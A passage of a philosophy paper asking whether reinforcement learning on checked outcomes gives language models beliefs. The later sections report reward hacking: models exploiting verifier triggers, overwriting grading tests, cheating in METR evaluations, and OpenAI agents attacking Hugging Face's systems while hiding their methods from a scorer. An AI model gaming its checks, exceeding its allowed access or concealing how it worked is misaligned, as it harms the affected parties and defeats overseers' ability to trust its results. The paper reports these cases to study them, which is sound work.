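Published arguments have connected later training with the content of a model's states, mostly in discussions of human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could refer to things in the world without a person to interpret them. In their view, a state refers to a thing only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying that information. They think a model trained only on text can meet the first condition, because the people who wrote the text interacted with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

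The function is harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing something accurately. In their argument from post-training, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and prefer whichever contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the network to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. This strengthens internal states because they help the model get the facts right, so tracking those facts becomes their selected function. The model may still make many mistakes, but its internal states now have a function that they can fail to perform.

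Their conclusion is weaker than that of the five-premise argument. They claim that some states and outputs of language models have meaning of their own, but do not address whether the models have mental states. They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can give states such functions in limited domains like board games, which would count against premise 5.

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, it matters whether outcomes affect training, not how close the model is to the physical world. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks a request into simple steps, which the robot carries out. The developers did not further train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about. They expect more from systems whose developers train the whole model to control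 a robot, because success in handling objects then helps select the model's internal states.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that pretraining is what makes language models so impressive, that the later stages of training add fairly little to it, and that it would be odd if those stages made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are different things, since many simple organisms have meaningful states and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without having any. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod prefers to start from theories of linguistic meaning, on which the meaning of a speaker's words depends on a language that already exists. This may explain how a model can write a meaningful sentence, but it would not show that the model believes it.

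Williams makes a similar argument by asking which outcomes stabilised a disposition, as with the frog. When human raters mark down false or incoherent answers, training penalises those answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness". The truth of the remaining answers is then one cause of the model's present dispositions.

This change in what counts as success affects how we should interpret experiments. Williams discusses one in which Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity that city names produced in two language models. Moving the activity away from the pattern that matched a city's true latitude and longitude made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving it closer improved them only slightly. Neither model had been trained on human feedback, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text, not how many were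 correct. For a model trained on human feedback, the number of correct answers would be the right measure. The two measures could lead to different conclusions about what a model's states represent.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, come closest to the conclusion about belief. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. If I imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, I represent something false, but I have done nothing wrong. If I believe it, I have made a mistake, even if the belief gives me confidence in the kitchen, because the standard of correctness for beliefs is truth. The standard for a pretrained model's states, however, is only how well they predict the data. The model may represent the world in order to predict text, but if a simpler and less accurate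 representation predicted the text better, it would be correct by that standard.

Hofweber and colleagues think later training can change this standard. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states because they help make the answers truthful, and those states can become beliefs. A model might also acquire beliefs through a camera, or through pretraining on text that people selected because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because truth has to be part of what the states are for. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that a human rater rewards what she believes to be true, so training may select states for matching her beliefs rather than the facts.

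### When a program does the judging

A verifier that runs the model's code partly avoids this difficulty. A human rater who reads the refund program will lower the reward for the missing guard only if she notices it, and a confident explanation might persuade her that the program works. When a verifier runs the program on the records, the program crashes whether or not anyone expected it to. Human opinion still matters earlier, when somebody writes the task and supplies the trusted solution. If that solution contains a mistake, the verifier will reward the same mistake every time, whereas a rater might eventually notice it.

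Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine raters who prefer answers because they are true, whereas a verifier that runs tests checks only whether the code works. A model could therefore put false comments next to working code and still earn the full reward. The argument of Hofweber and colleagues does not apply directly to checked outcomes, because tests select internal states for making programs work, and we need premise 1 to get from there to truth. Replacing the rater with a program thus connects the reward more directly to the facts, but makes the argument depend more heavily on success semantics.

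Using a program instead of human raters also narrows the range of facts that can be checked. Human raters can judge answers about history, medicine or the law, however imperfectly, but a program can check them only if someone has already specified which answers to accept.

### Premise 2: would a different fact have changed the network differently?

Premise 2 is that success depends on facts other than facts about text. We can test this by asking whether training would have changed the network differently if a fact had been different but everything people wrote, including the documents, the task and any answer key, had stayed the same. Unless the text stays the same, the test can't distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning. If Poland had moved its capital, for example, people would eventually have written different things, so pretraining would have changed the network differently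 too. When the text is kept the same, pretraining always fails the test, because the same documents produce the same adjustments whatever the world is like.

Code passes this test, because the same attempts at the same task can have different effects on the network depending on the records. Suppose a program generates the shop's records at random, and this time every customer happens to have had a refund. The model's eight attempts are identical to the earlier ones. All eight now pass, so they all have an advantage of zero and the network doesn't change. If even one customer had had no refund, training would have made the two attempts with the guard more probable and the other six less probable.

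Premise 2 requires that success depend on something other than what people tend to write, which can be a fact about what happens inside a computer. Records are only characters in a file, but whether a new program crashes on a new set of them still qualifies, since nobody may ever have written about that program or those records.

Tasks pass the test if the environment has a state of its own. In the simulated household described earlier, two kitchens may look the same to the agent until it opens a cupboard. If the mug is inside, the agent can take it and put it on the shelf, but if the mug is in a drawer, the command to take it fails. The result differs even though the agent has read and written the same text up to that point.

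Training fails the test when a language model simulates the environment. If a real hotel doubled its prices, the simulator would still generate the same reply, so the agent's training would not change. At most, this kind of training depends on facts about the simulation. Training on factual questions with a fixed answer key, like the one about Poland's capital, also fails the test. Premise 2 is therefore true of some training with verifiable rewards and false of the rest, depending on what the verifier uses to check the outcome.

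### Theorems that could not have been false

Mathematics is the best-documented subject for this kind of training, but the test is hard to apply there. Suppose the answer to a competition problem depends on the fact that 91 = 7 × 13. To find out whether the network would have changed differently if this had been false, we would have to imagine a situation in which 91 is not 7 × 13, and there is no such situation. Changing the answer key would change what somebody wrote, not the arithmetic.

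Some checks do not need an answer key. If the model proposes 3 as a solution to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, a program can substitute 3 for x and calculate 9 − 15 + 6 = 0. The reward then no longer depends on an answer somebody wrote down in advance. But 3 is necessarily a solution, so we still cannot compare this case with one in which it isn't.

The same difficulty affects premise 1. The belief that the list may be empty divides the ways the world could be into two groups, those where it may be empty and those where it may not. But 91 = 7 × 13 and the square root of 2 is irrational in every way the world could be. Any action that succeeds in every case where the first theorem is true therefore also succeeds in every case where the second is true, so "succeeds if p" cannot distinguish one theorem from another. It cannot distinguish false mathematical beliefs either. For example, there are no cases in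 which 91 is prime, so every action trivially succeeds in all such cases.

Some followers of Ramsey avoid the problem by restricting the theory to contingent beliefs, beliefs about matters that could have been otherwise. Rumfitt presents Mellor's principle as a theory of contingent beliefs only. Rumfitt (2014) explains in *Truth and Meaning* that R. B. Braithwaite applied the same restriction to his own account, in which believing something means being disposed to act as if it were so when it matters. The restricted theory does not cover the theorems that a model relies on to solve DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematical problems. To cover those theorems, the theory needs another way to tell mathematical beliefs apart.

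**Beliefs about sentences.** The philosopher Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so he faces the same problem. He proposes that when we say someone believes a theorem, we may be reporting a belief that a sentence, such as "91 = 7 × 13", expresses a truth. That belief could have been false, because the signs in the sentence could have meant something else.

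This gives different theorems different contents. It also fits training with an answer key fairly well, since the reward depends on whether the model produces a string that counts as correct. But it turns mathematical beliefs into beliefs about text, so it defends premise 1 but undermines premise 2. It also separates some beliefs that the reward does not separate. A verifier that accepts both 8/5 and 1.6 rewards the number however it is written, but believing that one sentence is true is different from believing that the other is.

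Alternatively, the content of a belief could be a structure made of parts. If the content of the belief that 91 = 7 × 13 is made of the three numbers and multiplication, it differs from the content of the belief about the square root of 2 because it has different parts. Stern, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, notes that several puzzles about belief reports have led people to argue for more finely divided contents, but develops an alternative that keeps possible worlds and appeals to context. Rumfitt suggests in *Truth and Meaning* that different notions of content may be best for different theoretical purposes.

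That is a sensible attitude if we already know what someone believes and want the best way to describe it. For the model, we still have to explain how an internal state acquired these parts. Success may explain this indirectly. The model might use the same internal state for the number 7 in arithmetic and in writing a program that seats 91 guests at 13 tables of seven. The seating plan can fail for ordinary reasons, such as the tables having only six chairs. If the state gets its content from tasks like this, it may keep that content when the model does pure arithmetic. But this explanation requires the model to use the same state in both cases, which only experiments on its internal activity could show.

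**Differences in use.** Another possibility is to use Mellor's method of separating beliefs by the actions they cause. The belief that 91 = 7 × 13 could lead someone to order 13 tables, and the belief that the square root of 2 is irrational would not, so they are clearly different beliefs. In the pub example, however, the different actions also had different conditions for success, because a cider drinker needs the pub to have cider and a beer drinker does not. Two theorems do not differ in this way, because neither could have been false. The different actions therefore show that there are two beliefs, but not what either belief is about.

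Rumfitt's *Tempered Pragmatism* has a broader notion of use, which includes people's grounds for accepting a statement and the consequences they draw from it. A statement has whatever truth and falsity conditions best fit its use. This suits reasoning models, because we can see them dividing 91 by 7 and concluding that 91 is not prime. But Rumfitt doesn't think that use can replace the notion of truth. He considers a proposal by Michael Dummett in which the belief that it is raining makes someone who wants to stay dry put on a hat, and makes someone who wants to do public penance stand bareheaded in the marketplace. We could work out from this that the belief is about rain only if we already knew what the two people wanted and what else they believed.

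Theorems remain difficult even if truth is taken as a basic notion. For Rumfitt, a statement's truth conditions are all the possible states of affairs in which it would be true, so any two theorems would seem to share all their truth conditions. They could still differ in their obvious truth conditions, the ones we ask about when we check whether someone understands a statement. Rumfitt mentions this option for philosophers who identify content with what a person grasps in understanding a statement. A belief's content would then depend partly on what its holder finds obvious, whereas Ramsey explained his chicken's belief by the conditions under which its actions would be useful.

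**Facts about the question.** For a model in training, it may help more to consider how the same state works across many questions. Although no theorem could have been false, a question could have contained a different number. Suppose an internal state tends to occur when the number in the question is divisible by 7, and makes the model try dividing by 7. This step helps if the number is 91 but not if it is 92. Since the question could have contained either number, it is a contingent fact that its number is divisible by 7. The state therefore has an ordinary success condition, and training can strengthen the state because that condition often holds when the state occurs.

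This relaxes the test for premise 2, because a different number means someone wrote a different question. But it still separates the reward stage from pretraining. If the verifier calculates the result for each new number, the rewarded answer changes with the correct result, even where people commonly write the wrong one.

Checked outcomes still cannot settle the content of some mathematical beliefs. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, so a state that registers equal sides would succeed and fail on the same triangles as one that registers equal angles. To tell these states apart, we would have to look at how the model detects each property. The theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers does not contain a number that could vary from one question to the next. A proof checker would reject a proof of a different theorem, but it does so by comparing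 formal statements, which brings us back to Stalnaker's beliefs about sentences.

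## Passing the check and getting it right

According to Premise 3, a model's belief is about the fact that success depends on, not merely about the verifier's verdict. In the refund example, the fact is that some customer may have an empty list, and the verdict is the 1 that a program gets for passing. Training responds only to the verdict, so a wrong program that gets a 1 strengthens the internal states behind it just as a right one does. A sceptic can therefore say that training kept the state because it helped programs pass, and that the model, if it believes anything, believes that a program with a guard will pass.

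### Flies, food or small dark things

Philosophers have long had a similar disagreement about the frog. Its habit of snapping survived because of what it caught, but we can describe the catch as flies, as food or as small dark moving things. Ruth Millikan's theory favors food, because food kept frogs alive. A fly without nourishment would have done nothing for them, and a nourishing beetle would have served as well. Karen Neander preferred the third description, because it matches what the frog's visual system detects. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has correctly registered something small, dark and moving, and is merely unlucky that the pellet isn't food.

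In the reward stage, passing the check corresponds to food, because it is what strengthened the model's states. A right answer corresponds to the fly, which usually provides the food. The small dark thing corresponds to whatever feature of the text triggers the state, such as a division by the length of a list. So far the comparison favours the sceptic, because a model gains nothing from a right answer that fails the check, just as a frog gains nothing from a fly without nourishment.

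But a program usually passes because it works, so the fact that it works helps to cause the verdict. Ramsey's chicken is a closer comparison. Suppose the chicken learns from the taste of the caterpillars. It would learn to avoid harmless caterpillars that taste foul but not poisonous ones that have no taste. Its learning follows taste rather than poison, yet Ramsey could still describe it as believing that the caterpillars are poisonous. If the nearest cause of learning always determined the content of a belief, an animal that learns from feedback could learn beliefs only about its own sensations. The sceptic therefore needs a better argument than the fact that the update follows the verdict.

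One could also defend premise 3 on the ground that developers choose verifiers for detecting right answers and repair the verifiers when they fail to. But this gives the function of detecting right answers to the verifier, not to the model's states, because training strengthens a state that exploits a flaw in the verifier until somebody repairs the flaw.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of similar problems. In 970 of them the answer is right and passes the check, in 20 it is wrong and passes, and in 10 it is right and fails. The check is correct in 97% of the attempts. In the other 30, the update still follows the check's result, which makes the 20 wrong answers more probable and the 10 right ones less probable.

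The verifier accepted every wrong answer it received, so although its verdict matches the truth in 970 of the thousand attempts, this does not show that the truth explains nearly all the verdicts. If we treat the thousand attempts as one large group, the mean reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.0995, so each attempt that passes has an advantage of about +0.10 and each that fails has one of about −9.95. The average advantage is then −0.002 for right answers and +0.10 for wrong ones, so training on this batch slightly favours wrong answers.

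Such a batch could occur late in training, when the model has stopped making the mistakes that the verifier catches. An earlier batch might look quite different:

| Batch | Right, passes | Right, fails | Wrong, passes | Wrong, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 297 | 3 | 14 | 686 |
| Late in training | 970 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

In the earlier batch, right answers have an average advantage of about +1.47 and wrong ones about −0.63. Because being right makes a large difference to the reward, training strengthens a state that helps the model to be right. To find out whether the truth explains why training kept a state, we need to know how much more often right answers passed than wrong ones while the state was growing stronger, which a high rate of agreement at the end does little to show.

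Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, use a standard measure of this difference:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that pass) − (share of right answers that fail)

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. The earlier batch has a J of 0.97 (1 − 0.02 − 0.01), and the late batch has a J of −0.01 (1 − 1 − 0.01). One analysis in the survey predicts that a model learns when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. J can also change while the verifier stays the same. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing them grew stronger.

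A high J means that the truth mattered to the reward, but the content of a state also depends on what the errors have in common. Suppose the 30 errors are random, so that nothing in the problem or the answer sets them apart. Then no internal state could predict them, and a state that registers the right answer earns as much reward as any state can, so the verdict gives the state nothing further to represent. But if all 20 wrong answers share a feature that makes the verifier accept them, a state that produces this feature earns reward that the truth can't explain.

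Gupta and Joshi find that training outcomes follow the same division. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test even though researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.85%. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, and some models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the rewarded answers may not explain all of the improvement. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging, even when they are rare at first.

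### Errors in mathematics and in code

When a verifier rejects some right answers but accepts no wrong ones, passing still requires being right. Rule-based mathematical verifiers mostly err in this way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), one such verifier rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones on a set of 500 problems. One problem asked for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has it with probability 1/5. The model correctly answered 0.028672, but the verifier rejected this because the reference answer was written as the fraction 448/15625.

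These rejections can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such errors to differences in language, especially when the model's answer or the reference answer contains ordinary words. Training with such a verifier rewards a model for getting the probability right and writing it in the expected form. The model may learn a habit of notation, but its state representing the probability still helps only when the probability is right.

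When a verifier passes wrong answers, a model can succeed without being right, which is the more serious problem for premise 3. Language-model verifiers often make this error. On the same 500 problems, one of them rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a malformed response that had copied a sum with the wrong signs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) combines rules with a language model, which judges only the answers that the rules have rejected. This recovers some right answers but risks letting wrong ones through.

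Tests for code sometimes reject correct solutions and sometimes accept wrong ones. The best evidence comes from audits of benchmarks, which are used to evaluate finished models, not to train them. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 bug-fixing problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task had not mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a model that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail.

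The audit does not show what any model's training rewarded, but it suggests what training on such tests would reward. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly mention. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that later versions of the software might have this setting, then wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI concluded that the model had learned about the software's release notes in training. The model's success depended on knowing what people had written about the software as well as how to fix it, so training on these tests would partly reward recall of text, as pretraining does.

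OpenAI at first recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Some of the benchmark's tests also reject correct code, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Software engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The figure was 4.1% in a separate review, in which AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, so careful reviewers can disagree about what is wrong with a check.

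### When training finds the errors

Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with verifiers that wrongly accepted any response containing a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. A model learns to exploit a flaw only if it already produces the trigger occasionally and the trigger earns more reward than honest attempts.

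The sceptic is right about the state that produces "python". That state made no difference to whether the sums were right, so only the verdict explains why training kept it. Other cases are less clear. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models that had to find the rule behind a set of labelled examples. Many skipped the rule and listed each example's label, which the verifier accepted because it checked only the labels. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

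A list of labels passes only if the labels are right, so the states behind it may be about facts, such as that the seventh example belongs to the group, even though they are not about the rule. If the refund tests never included a customer without refunds, they would reward programs that work for customers with refunds. A flawed check often tests a different and usually narrower fact than its designers intended. The reward then supports that fact as the content, rather than the one we would have named from the task description.

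Weak tests do not always lead to hacking. In one study in the survey, tests that let wrong programs through inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. In another, models could overwrite the tests used to grade them, and two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views of such results. One is that the reward stage is robust to the verifier's errors and any hacking comes from the base model. The other is that the reward stage makes hacking much more common.

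In the paper's experiments, hacking increased when the same wrong move worked across many questions, and the effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. A trick that works on one question is hard to find again on the next unless it works on both, just as a belief about milk is useful because many errands depend on the milk. The paper also compares two repairs to a verifier that removed equally many errors. The resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy, so the number of errors alone could not have predicted that accuracy.

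### Beliefs about the scorer

Once models can find and exploit flaws, even measuring their abilities requires a choice between the fact of whether a model did the task and the verdict of the check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out, which METR counts as cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

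If METR counts cheating as failure, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If it leaves those attempts out, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and if it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these values robust. They differ more than twentyfold solely because of how they treat attempts that satisfied the scorer without doing the task as intended. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so these attempts are not evidence of a fixed disposition. The attempts also come from an evaluation, so they do not show what the model's training rewarded.

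A later incident gives better grounds for attributing beliefs about a scorer. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI agents in a security evaluation went far beyond their assigned tasks and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already produce the answers the scorer required, but they expected it to also check how they had obtained them, so they put much effort into hiding their method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

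Ramsey's formula fits this behaviour closely. Hiding where an answer came from is useful if and only if the scorer checks where it came from. The scorer did not, so the agents' belief was false and their effort was wasted. According to METR, they had formed the belief by reading a paper about the evaluation. The belief's content therefore can't come from this scorer's past verdicts, which had never rewarded hiding anything. The agents also needed to keep track of files, programs and one another's work. A state that registered only "this will pass" would not have helped them find out how the scorer worked.

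METR based its conclusions on the agents' messages and written reasoning, and it relied heavily on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long records. Still, the agents' wasted effort is separate evidence, because it is hard to explain unless something in them represented a check that did not exist.

There are two ways to interpret a model that exploits its verifier. Suppose the refund program's tests stop including customers without refunds, and after more training the model stops writing guards. Perhaps the state that used to register a possibly empty list now registers only whether the tests will contain an empty list. In that case, the model has lost its belief about the list and has a belief about the scorer instead. Or perhaps the model still registers that the list may be empty, also registers that the tests don't cover this, and leaves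 out the guard because its goal is to score well.

On the second interpretation, premise 3 is true even of a model that cheats, provided the model has goals, which is a separate question. We cannot tell from the model's behaviour in training which interpretation is right. Actions depend on both beliefs and goals, so different beliefs combined with different goals can produce the same action, as when the thirsty student and her flatmate open the same fridge for opposite reasons.

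### Changing the check and keeping the fact

An experimenter can distinguish between the interpretations by changing the check without changing the facts. The simplest way is to tell the trained model that the next set of tests will include customers without refunds. If the model still distinguishes lists that may be empty from those that can't be, it should start writing guards again at once, and only where they are needed. If it has lost the distinction, it will either continue to omit guards or add them everywhere. The experimenter can also ask the model whether its program would crash for a customer without refunds, in a setting where neither answer earns a better score.

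A stronger test would examine the network while training continues with a changed verifier. If the state is about the verdict, when it occurs should change to match the new check. If it is about the list, it should keep occurring whenever a list may be empty, and only its influence on the guard should change. The experimenter could then switch the state on artificially. If it is about the list, this should affect the model's warnings to a user as well as the code it submits.

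Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) cites two examples. Helff and colleagues expose shortcuts by restating a puzzle in a different but logically equivalent form, where a correct rule still works but a list of the old labels does not. Khalifa and colleagues built an environment that separates the reward from success at the real task.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) varies the check more systematically. It uses tasks for which a program can calculate the true reward of every attempt, and compares training on that reward with training on seven degraded verifiers, each with a fault at a single stage. One verifier that was too lenient lowered the true reward in every repetition, and another lowered it further. The facts were the same throughout, so the differences in what the models learned to do came from the check alone. However,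 the experiment covered only models with four billion parameters and one type of task. A lower true reward is also compatible with both interpretations, since a model may perform worse because it no longer registers the facts, or because it registers them and does something else.

If the check and the fact always agreed in training, we could not tell which of them a state is about, even from a complete record of that training. The historical reading then leaves the state's content open, as it does for a frog that has only ever met nourishing flies. The forward-looking reading can still settle the content, because the state may later guide actions that no verifier will judge, such as advising someone whose new shop has not yet given a refund.

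### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Even a verifier that is always correct about the final answer can reward a flawed argument. As Gupta and Joshi point out, whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer wants to reward.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers tends to improve the reasoning anyway. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the probability that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are:

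sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, attempts with sound reasoning have an average advantage of about +1.00 and those with flawed reasoning about −0.43. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common whenever α is greater than β. The difference α − β measures how well a right answer indicates sound reasoning, just as J measures how well a pass indicates a right answer.

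Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not be greater than β. A bias from pretraining can happen to produce right answers, and training then strengthens it. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model and had another language model judge its reasoning. Among the trained model's right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training. But after 180 steps, when the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

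In other experiments, the reasoning got worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, taught models to analyse chess positions by listing possible moves, estimating the chance of winning after each and choosing one. They then rewarded only the choice of move. One model's accuracy in finding the best move rose from 21.5% to 54.1%, but the share of positions in which it chose the move it had rated highest fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. In a second model, this share fell from 96.1% to 72.1%. The accuracy of a small model trained on school mathematics rose from 44.6% to 76.0%, while the share of its answers that matched its reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

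The theorem suggests a reason. Before the reward stage, the first chess model nearly always followed its own ratings but seldom found the best move, so following them cannot have helped much. If the ratings were poor, the model could do better by ignoring them, and the reward did not favor correcting them.

The argument from checked outcomes to belief therefore can't assume that a model's written reasoning expresses the beliefs that guide its actions. A sentence that gives a move an 87% chance of winning seems to express a belief about the position. If the model then plays a different move, we can't use that move's success to work out what the sentence means. Some other internal state guided the choice, and that state may respond to something superficial. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that models trained only on outcomes sometimes relied on signs in the notation, such as the "#"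 that marks checkmate.

Checking the intermediate claims too largely prevented the decline. With a reward for accurate ratings and other verifiable steps, the first chess model found the best move in 54.5% of positions and followed its own ratings in 98.5%. The small mathematics model kept its accuracy, at 76.3%, and 90.5% of its arithmetic steps were correct, up from 65.8% with rewards for answers alone. The truth of each step now affects the reward directly. But each step also has its own verifier, and the chess ratings are checked against the estimates of a chess engine, which can be wrong about who is winning.

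## Which goals the states serve and which states earn the reward

Premise 4 is that the reward strengthens particular internal states, and that these states serve varying goals, as beliefs do. A belief about milk can help someone to fetch a drink or to hide a bottle, whereas a habit produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. A rewarded outcome is not enough to establish this premise, because a good outcome can be weak evidence about the states behind it. For example, a chess model can rate one move highest and then play another.

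### Crashing the program on purpose

In the refund example, the model's state led it to write a guard. Suppose a user now gives the same model somebody else's refund program, which has no guard, and asks for a set of records that will crash it. The program refuses to load records that break the shop's rules. If the rules allow a customer without refunds, the model can succeed by including one. A belief that the list may be empty should help whether the user wants a working program or a crash, but a habit of writing guards would be useless for causing the crash.

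The crash task also fixes a weakness of the original example, where an unnecessary guard does almost no harm. A mistaken crash test fails because the program rejects the records and doesn't crash. A user who wants the shortest working program would also reject an unnecessary guard. Across these tasks, acting on the state succeeds only if the list may be empty, as Whyte's principle requires.

The reward stage seldom includes tasks with such opposite goals. DeepSeek's programming questions, for example, asked for code that passes tests. An experimenter could train a model only on writing programs and then, without further training, ask it to make a program crash. If suppressing the state made the model worse at both tasks, but only when lists may be empty, the same state would be serving both goals.

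Instructions could supply the missing variety. The verifier always returns the same kind of number, but what earns a 1 depends on the task. The model could be described as having a new goal with each instruction, or as having reward as its only goal, with each instruction specifying how to earn it. Either description allows us to tell beliefs apart. A courier who works only for money still needs true beliefs about addresses, and those beliefs are not about money. But if reward is the only goal, every success includes the verifier's approval, and comparing tasks cannot remove that condition because all of them share it.

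### Whose goals they are

A theory that explains beliefs by the desires they help to satisfy must also explain what would satisfy a desire. A desire for milk has content too, since it is for milk rather than juice. If we explain this content by the actions that the desire causes together with beliefs about milk, the explanation is circular. Dokic and Engel doubt that anyone can explain desires independently of beliefs.

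In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) compare three problems, each of which involves a model of the world, a goal and an agent's behaviour, and requires two of these to work out the third. Planning uses the model and the goal to work out how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the behaviour and the model to work out the goal. Their own method uses the behaviour and the goal to work out the model. If we have only the behaviour, they point out, we may be able to assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random.

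A programmed reward supplies the goal. In the crash task, the verifier runs the program on the model's records and returns a 1 if the program crashes. This rule defines success without reference to what the model wants or believes, so it avoids the circularity, at least on the historical reading.

The fact that developers wrote the rule does not by itself show that the goal is theirs and that the model only borrows it. Frogs did not choose to need food, either. Natural selection determined what counted as success for them, and their dispositions developed to achieve it. Developers likewise decide which outcomes earn the reward, but they do not decide which internal states will earn it, and they usually do not know which ones will.

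The objection is stronger for requests that no verifier has scored. A user might ask for a report that will not embarrass the company in front of its auditors. No outcome in training determined what would satisfy this request, so its content comes from the user's words and whatever the model does with them. If the model handles the request with states that training shaped on similar tasks, the reward has indirectly helped determine the goal's content. Otherwise, the model serves a purpose that only the user has.

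### When training gives a system goals

A heart can pump well or badly, so it has a function, but it does not pursue anything. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what a system needs to have goals as well. Butlin starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a system must learn to respond to an internal state because that state is correlated with something in its environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition. Its visual state comes to cause pecking because the state occurs when red pellets are in front of it.

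AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets the condition. It learned to connect an internal pattern with the label "panda" because the pattern occurred when it was shown pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks Dretske's theory is too permissive because AlexNet does not seem to pursue a goal. Its labels do not affect which picture comes next, and its training corrects each label separately. In reinforcement learning, an output can change the system's situation and lead to reward several steps later. According to Butlin, an agent selects its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their instrumental value, which is their contribution to success over a whole episode of interaction with an environment.

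Pretraining does not meet this condition. The next word in the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model cannot learn to choose words for what they make possible later. Training on tasks with many steps clearly meets it. In the simulated household, opening a cupboard earns no reward, but the agent may find a mug inside that it can then put on the shelf.

Training on a single answer is harder to classify. If the whole solution counts as one output, the model answers a question and receives a score, and its answer has no effect on the next question. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses between options with different chances of reward while its situation stays the same. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve such problems as agents.

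If each token counts as an output, the verdict changes, since every token becomes part of the input for the next and the final score can reinforce an early step because of what it led to. It is still debatable whether the model's own growing text is an environment it interacts with. Someone doing long division on paper is acting, but her goals and beliefs do not come from the paper. Models that call a calculator or run code partway through a solution avoid this difficulty, because something outside the model responds to them.

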